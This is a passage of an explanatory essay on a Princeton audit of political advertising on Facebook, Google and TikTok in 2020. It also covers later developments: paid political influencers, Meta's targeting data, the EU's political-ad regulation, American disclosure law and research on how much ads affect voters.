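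The 83% also leaves out the millions of non-political ads that Facebook correctly ignored, and all the ads that advertisers themselves declared as political. In the United States, Facebook missed only about 1% of the ads from clearly political advertisers, and at most 0.17% of those from advertisers registered with the FEC or on similar lists of major political spenders. Undeclared campaign ads are therefore unlikely to have left large gaps in the Princeton team's Facebook data.

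Facebook's enforcement contributed little to that success. The same American advertisers failed to declare 11,356 ads, and Facebook caught 416 of them. Enforcement also did little to deter repeat offenders, since all 75 advertisers with the most violations kept advertising. After the election, when Facebook temporarily banned political ads in the US, 1,018 advertisers that had previously run only declared political ads placed 71,426 undeclared ones. The ads Facebook missed after the election included some from a US senator who had run for president.

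This is much stronger evidence of inconsistency than the surviving copies, because the researchers compared Facebook's decisions with a written rule. But it covers only one rule on one platform, and it doesn't show whether Google's removals were correct.

### TikTok's election banner

During the campaign, TikTok labeled some videos with a banner that read "Get info on the U.S. elections" and linked to a voting guide. The banner appeared on 243,440 (48.2%) of the 505,062 videos in the Princeton dataset that had a hashtag from the team's political list.

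The team used logistic regression, which predicts the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, to see which videos got the label. The model adds a coefficient for each feature of a video to a constant of −4.60. For a video with #biden and every other variable at zero, the sum is −4.60 + 5.63 = 1.03, which converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.03), or about 74%. The same calculation applies to the other hashtags.

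| Hashtag | Predicted chance of an election label |
|---|---|
| None of the six below | 1% |
| #gun | 2% |
| #blm | 2% |
| #abortion | 4% |
| #vote | 72% |
| #biden | 74% |
| #trump | 77% |

TikTok seems to have followed a fairly clear rule here: it labelled videos about the election and mostly left other political topics alone.

Popularity also affected whether a video was labelled. The paper's text describes views and likes as unrelated to labelling, but its table shows small but statistically significant negative effects. With a million views and 100,000 likes, and everything else unchanged, the #biden video's predicted chance of being labelled falls from 74% to 62%. The creator's popularity had a larger effect. If the creator averages 100,000 likes per video, the original #biden video's chance falls from 74% to 60%. Videos with more shares and comments, however, were more likely to be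 labelled.

The researchers also found creators who used election hashtags on several videos, only some of which TikTok had labelled. The difference may come from when the videos were posted. Axios' *TikTok rolls out in-app elections guide* (2020) reported that TikTok launched its election guide on September 29, but the team's videos date back to September 1. If TikTok labelled mainly new videos, a creator's early September posts would lack the banner whatever they were about. The regression doesn't include the posting date, so it cannot test this.

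The 48.2% is also hard to interpret because the list of hashtags was a search pattern that included short strings such as "alm", "right" and "reps". Such a pattern normally matches parts of words. If it did here, the sample would also contain videos that TikTok had no reason to put an election banner on, such as those tagged #calm, #copyright or #reps (meaning exercise repetitions).

### Influencers and TikTok's ban

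Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues read the profiles of the political influencers they followed on TikTok and found two with links to PACs, six with links to political NGOs, four selling political merchandise and 18 asking for donations. In their summary of the audit, they make much stronger claims, writing that the influencers were "often linked with PACs" and that campaigns "appear to have used influencers" without adequate disclosure.

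Two out of 96 is too few to call "often", and even those profiles don't show that anyone was paid. A supporter may link to a PAC without being paid, and a request for donations may benefit only the influencer. But the profiles can't rule out payments either, since an influencer hiding a deal would not mention it there. The study shows that political content reached a huge audience on a platform with no political ads, but not whether campaigns paid for any of it.

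Other researchers soon found that some political organisations did pay influencers. The Mozilla Foundation reported in *Research findings* that several American TikTok influencers had received or been promised compensation, which could mean money, gifts or trips. It also found that TikTok did not actively enforce its rule requiring influencers to disclose such partnerships. Semafor reported that by 2024 both presidential campaigns were spending millions of dollars on creators.

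The most detailed evidence comes from California's 2026 primary for governor, because the state requires campaigns to report payments that pass through intermediaries. Tom Steyer's campaign paid 17 influencers at least $5,000 each, according to a New York Times investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026). One of them, who has more than 14 million TikTok followers, received $400,000. Katie Porter's campaign paid 12 influencers a total of $139,500. Reporters found three TikTok posts by influencers her campaign had paid that lacked the disclosure California law required. On seven more, viewers could find the disclosure only in a hidden section for comments flagged as potentially offensive. Porter said her campaign had complied with all laws.

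TikTok's ban may have made this worse. One of the influencers, whom Porter's campaign paid $22,000, told the reporters that he and the campaign had agreed to put the disclosure in the comments because TikTok removes paid political posts.

In federal races, such payments are much harder to trace. Much of the money comes from nonprofit groups that don't have to report their spending to the FEC, according to the Miami Herald. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, therefore ran a sting in October 2026. Posing as a consulting firm, it emailed 60 political influencers and offered them up to $2,000 for a TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate if they hid the payment. According to Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026), 21 said they were interested and raised no objection, while five declined. In the headline of *Pay to Say* (2026), NewsGuard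 reported that 35% of influencers agreed to the deal, which overstates the result a little because they had only expressed interest by email and had not published a video.

These videos would have broken an explicit rule. TikTok's *Politics, Governments, and Elections* (2025) bans all paid political content, including paid posts by creators, and also bars PACs and political merchandise. A new American joint venture has set TikTok's US moderation policy since January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but the ban was still in force that autumn. Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026), in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*, note that campaigns were hiring creators for TikTok anyway, and that creators can evade the rule by not disclosing the deal.

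TikTok can enforce the ban more easily on ads that it sells itself, because it reviews them first, but it still makes mistakes. In 2024 it approved four test ads containing election misinformation, though the company said the ads never ran (Ortutay, 2024, *Watchdog says TikTok approved ads with election misinformation*). In October 2026, while campaigns were paying creators to post, TikTok reportedly refused ads for a documentary about Elon Musk because it considered them political (Chen, 2026, *TikTok reportedly bans ads for Musk documentary before its wider US release*).

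## What disclosures did the authors call for, and what has happened since?

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues end their study by calling on the FEC or another federal agency to require a set of disclosures. Each responds to an obstacle the team faced.

| Proposal | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| One identifier for each advertiser, valid on every platform | Matching advertisers to FEC records was slow and complicated |
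| One database of political ads from all platforms, run by a public or independent body | Google listed targeting and Facebook listed audiences, so nobody could compare the two |
| A common definition of political advertising that includes influencers | Facebook listed issue ads that Google left out, and neither library covered influencers |
| Full targeting and audience data for every ad | Most of Google's Spanish-language ads appeared to have no demographic targeting |
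| An account of how algorithms set price and reach, and of how platforms treat rival candidates equally | Biden and Trump paid different rates, for reasons the team could not determine |
| The date of and reason for each removal, with the ad kept in a neutral archive | 11,549 ads stayed up although the platform had removed identical ones |

The first proposal is to give advertisers identifiers. In the paper, it covers every advertiser, but in their summary of the audit, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues ask for identifiers only for entities registered with the FEC. The narrower version would leave out 45% of the advertisers in their Facebook data, including the Proposition 22 campaign.

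The proposal on algorithms is the vaguest. The authors want platforms to reveal whether they limit a candidate's reach, deliberately or not, but they don't say which figures would show it. Publishing the auction formula would not be enough, because two of its three terms are Meta's estimates, which vary from ad to ad. To explain the gap between Biden's and Trump's prices, an outsider would also need each ad's objective, its bidding method and the scores Meta gave it.

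### A standard for every ad

The team built on a 2021 proposal by Laura Edelson, Jason Chuang and three political scientists, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Standard for Universal Digital Ad Transparency*. It would cover any ad platform that meets one of three conditions:

- It runs ads that no human has reviewed.
- It targets or delivers ads by users' personal characteristics, other than location down to the postal code.
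- It reaches more than a third of American adults in a year.

Edelson and her co-authors knew of only two companies that met the third condition, Google and Facebook, and both met the other two conditions anyway. They admit that the one-third threshold is arbitrary. The first condition is better justified. A platform that relies on automated review finds many bad ads only after users have seen and reported them, so the public already does part of the checking and should have the data to do it properly.

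The platforms would have to disclose the content, impressions, targeting and delivery of all their ads, political or not, along with details of removals. The Federal Trade Commission would keep the data in public databases for up to seven years. Sponsored posts would count as ads if the platform could reasonably know they were sponsored, which would exclude posts by influencers who hide their deals.

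The Princeton proposals need an agreed definition of "political", which the authors concede is hard to write. A library of all ads wouldn't need one, because researchers could apply their own definition. They could also find political ads that a platform had missed, as Le Pochat and colleagues did on Facebook. But the archive would be far larger, and it would expose the marketing strategy of every shop and manufacturer that advertises.

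### Meta's targeting data

Meta had begun to release more targeting data by the time the study appeared. In May 2022, Facebook gave academics already using its 2020 targeting files a larger dataset, and new researchers could apply from September. Meta's *Updates and differences in the datasets* lists the changes. The old files covered only the United States and left out ads with fewer than 100 impressions. The new data cover every country where Meta verifies political advertisers, include ads with at least one impression, and grow each month. The lower threshold matters because, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute proposal, most of Facebook's political ads before the 2020 election had fewer than 100 impressions.

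The new dataset still has a serious gap for 2020. Meta warns in its *Table schema* that, for ads before November 2021, the data may wrongly show that an advertiser used no custom or lookalike audience if the advertiser later deleted it. For example, if a campaign aimed an ad at a list of donors in October 2020 and deleted the list after the election, the dataset may not record the list. The error affects the kind of targeting that presidential campaigns used most.

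Researchers also have to apply for access to the data, and may use it only to study "Meta's role in society", according to Meta. The public gets less detail, with a summary of how each advertiser targeted its ads over the past 7, 30 or 90 days. That is more than the Princeton team had, but it doesn't show whom an advertiser wanted to reach with a particular ad.

Even approved researchers have to wait for targeting data. On the first of each month, Meta adds ads published up to the 21st of the previous month. On that schedule, someone studying the midterm elections of November 3, 2026 would have had to wait until December 1 to see how ads published after October 21 were targeted.

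Facebook's privacy objection is strongest for an ad shown to a dozen people in one postal code who share a sensitive interest. A minimum audience size for disclosure would protect them, but it would also hide the narrowest targeting, which worries critics the most.

Meta also deletes political ads from its public library after seven years, starting with American ads in 2025, according to Who Targets Me's *The disappearing ad library*. The ads in the Princeton study should start to disappear in September 2027, although the team has published its own dataset.

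### What European law requires

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 10, 2025, contains rules close to several of the proposals. Political ads must carry a label and state who paid for them and how much. The regulation also requires disclosure of nearly everything the Princeton team wanted to know about targeting. If an online ad uses personal data for targeting or delivery, the people who see it must be able to learn which groups it was aimed at, what criteria included or excluded people, what kinds of personal data were used and how many people the ad reached.

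The regulation also provides for a public European repository, a single portal that keeps every online political ad in the EU for seven years after it last ran. Very large platforms must keep their own repositories and connect them to the portal, while smaller publishers must submit each ad within 72 hours.

The law only partly meets the other proposals. A platform that removes an ad must keep available the information about its sponsor, cost and targeting, but it doesn't have to show the ad itself. A researcher could therefore find out who paid for a removed ad but might be unable to look for surviving copies. Researchers and journalists can also request data directly from companies. The companies may give amounts as ranges to protect their commercial interests, as the ad libraries did in 2020.

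The auction also remains hidden. Sekwenz and Gsenger (2025) note in *Mapping Compliance* that outsiders can see how it works only through aggregate figures. The regulation requires an explanation of the logic behind targeting and delivery, but its articles on the subject don't require any explanation of how the auction sets prices.

Paid influencers' posts are another gap. According to the rights group Liberties, neither platforms nor influencers have to send these posts to the repository.

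The repository has been slow to launch. The European Commission published the technical rules in April 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/818* (2026). They assign an identifier to each data submission, which helps to track corrections but is not the advertiser identifier that the Princeton team wanted. A pilot version opened on October 12, 2026, but publishers don't have to use it. Their obligations begin only with the official launch, for which the Commission had not yet set a date, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026).

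Without the repository, the public depends largely on what campaigns and publishers choose to report. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025) examined disclosures from the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's first national test of the rules. Only 43 of 65 campaigns stated which media they had used. The liberal party D66, the biggest spender, did not say where its €2.4 million campaign had run. Enforcement was also uneven. In January 2026, Liberties found that Hungary had not yet set any penalties or designated an authority to enforce the regulation.

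A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to keep public repositories of all their ads, much as Edelson and her co-authors had proposed. In 2024 Mozilla and the Finnish company CheckFirst tested the repositories of 11 companies and found that none worked fully. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concludes that the law has so far failed to show whether platforms' measures against harmful advertising work. In November 2026 the Commission asked researchers, companies and journalists for evidence to help it write technical guidelines for the repositories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026).

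### Google and Meta leave the market

In response to the regulation, the two biggest sellers of online political ads stopped selling them in the EU. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop, and Meta stopped delivering the ads on October 6, 2025. If neither resumes sales, the European repository will open without the ads researchers most wanted to study.

The timing was unfortunate because Meta's European library had only recently improved greatly. For the 2024 European elections, Bär and colleagues could use it to see exactly how many people saw each ad and which ages and genders the advertiser had targeted.

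Researchers also lost access to old records in late September 2025, when Google's ad transparency tool stopped showing past and present political ads from all EU countries, according to 404 Media's *Google Just Removed Seven Years of Political Advertising History from 27 Countries*. The regulation's seven-year retention rule took effect about two weeks later.

What happened to Meta's archive is less clear. A columnist in The Irish Times (2025) accused both companies of deleting seven years of records. The evidence against Meta was that its library showed 83 active ads for the Irish presidential candidate Jim Gavin on a Sunday, but within days listed him as having run none in the past week. Those ads had vanished from view, but this doesn't prove that Meta removed its whole European archive. Who Targets Me could still link to a German political ad in Meta's library in September 2026.

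The companies gave somewhat different reasons for leaving. In *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, Google's head of public policy for Europe, Kroeber-Riel (2024), objected that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably at scale. She also said that there was no dependable data on local elections across 27 countries and that technical guidance might arrive too late. The European Commission did publish its guidelines on identifying political ads late, in October 2025, the same month the rules took full effect.

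Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) also cites legal uncertainty, but focuses on the limits on targeting. An advertiser or platform may use personal data for political ads only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person gave separate, explicit consent to political advertising. Profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, is banned. Campaigns could hardly have kept using uploaded lists and lookalike audiences as before.

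Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) argues that lawmakers should have required only disclosure and advertiser verification, without restricting targeting, and that the platforms would then probably have stayed. This is plausible for Meta but less convincing for Google, which had already restricted the targeting of election ads and whose main complaints were about identifying political ads at all. Google had also stopped accepting political ads in Canada in a dispute over a law requiring a public registry of them.

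The universal standard would solve part of Google's problem, since a platform that archives every ad doesn't have to pick out the political ones. But if political ads also have special targeting limits, the platform still has to identify them.

### American law

The United States has no federal equivalent. Congress has not passed the Honest Ads Act, and the FEC has dealt only with the notice that says who paid for an ad. In December 2022 it adopted a rule requiring this notice on political ads placed for a fee on another person's website, app or ad platform. The rule did not create an archive, and the commission left out a proposed clause on paying to promote content that might have covered some deals with influencers. Platforms therefore decide what to publish about federal campaigns, and researchers still depended on those voluntary disclosures in the 2026 midterms.

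Washington State has come much closer to the Princeton proposals. Its law requires companies that sell political ads to disclose, to anyone who asks, who paid for an ad, exactly how much they paid, and which audience it targeted and reached. Facebook banned ads for the state's own elections in late 2018, but many ran anyway. In 2022 a judge found that Meta had broken the disclosure law 822 times and imposed a penalty of $30,000 per violation, about $24.7 million in total. A state appeals court upheld the judgment in December 2024.

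The main legal obstacle to such laws is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from enforcing an online ad law against a group of newspapers. The law required websites to publish information about the buyers of political ads and keep records for state inspection. The court objected that the law singled out political speech and placed the burden on publishers, who could avoid it by refusing political ads, as Google had done in Maryland.

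The ruling is a serious problem for any law that treats political ads differently from others, but it doesn't rule out all the Princeton proposals. The court decided only how the law applied to the newspapers. Telling a newspaper what to print is also more intrusive than requiring Meta to publish figures it already gives its customers. The universal standard may be easier to defend because it applies to all ads. It would still compel companies to disclose information, so they would probably challenge it too.

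### Do small effects weaken the case?

The best test so far gives little support to the fear that targeted ads manipulate voters, which drove much of the demand for disclosure. With Meta's cooperation, Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from the feeds of a random subset of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for the six weeks before the 2020 election, then compared them with users who still saw the ads. They detected no effect on turnout, views of the candidates, political knowledge, polarisation, campaign donations or belief that the election was legitimate. The result was the same for Democrats and Republicans.

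The experiment removed both sides' ads at once. If a Biden ad and a Trump ad sway a voter equally in opposite directions, removing both changes nothing, even though each had an effect. The study therefore shows that political ads as a whole had little effect on the people who saw them, but not what would happen if one candidate paid twice as much for the same audience.

The same limitation matters in Germany, where Who Targets Me argues that the loss of online ads helped the far-right AfD in the Saxony-Anhalt election of September 2026. In the three months before the 2025 federal election, political advertisers spent about €14 million on the major platforms. The AfD's share was 2.75%, and the Greens spent around ten times as much as the AfD. The withdrawal clearly took more advertising away from the AfD's opponents than from the AfD. But Who Targets Me offers no evidence that this changed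 votes, and the American results are a reason to doubt that the effect was large.

Fears about microtargeting may also be exaggerated. AlgoSoc found that, across more than 113 elections, ads combining three or more targeting criteria made up only 7% of the median election's ad budget on Meta's platforms. But the number of criteria can be a misleading measure of precision, because an uploaded list of 5,000 lapsed donors counts as one criterion yet is far more precise than "women over 45 in Ohio who like gardening".

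These findings weaken the argument that the public needs disclosure to protect voters from irresistible ads, but they hardly affect the argument from accountability. Even if the ads persuade nobody, the public can have a legitimate interest in who funds a campaign and whether a platform charges rival candidates different prices. The experiment depended on data and controls that only Meta could provide, so without disclosure, outsiders cannot repeat such work unless Meta cooperates.

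Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues warn against treating transparency as the most important value in democratic politics. They want disclosures that serve other democratic aims, such as fairness between candidates. Broadcasters' public files serve that aim in television because the law limits what a station may charge a candidate, so a rival who finds a lower price in the files has grounds for a complaint. The files are useful in this way even though, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute proposal, stations upload contracts and invoices as PDFs in no standard format, leave out the content of the ads and have to keep the records for only two years. The Princeton team also calls for regulations to ensure fairness online, but doesn't say what a platform would have to do if its disclosures showed that one candidate was paying more.
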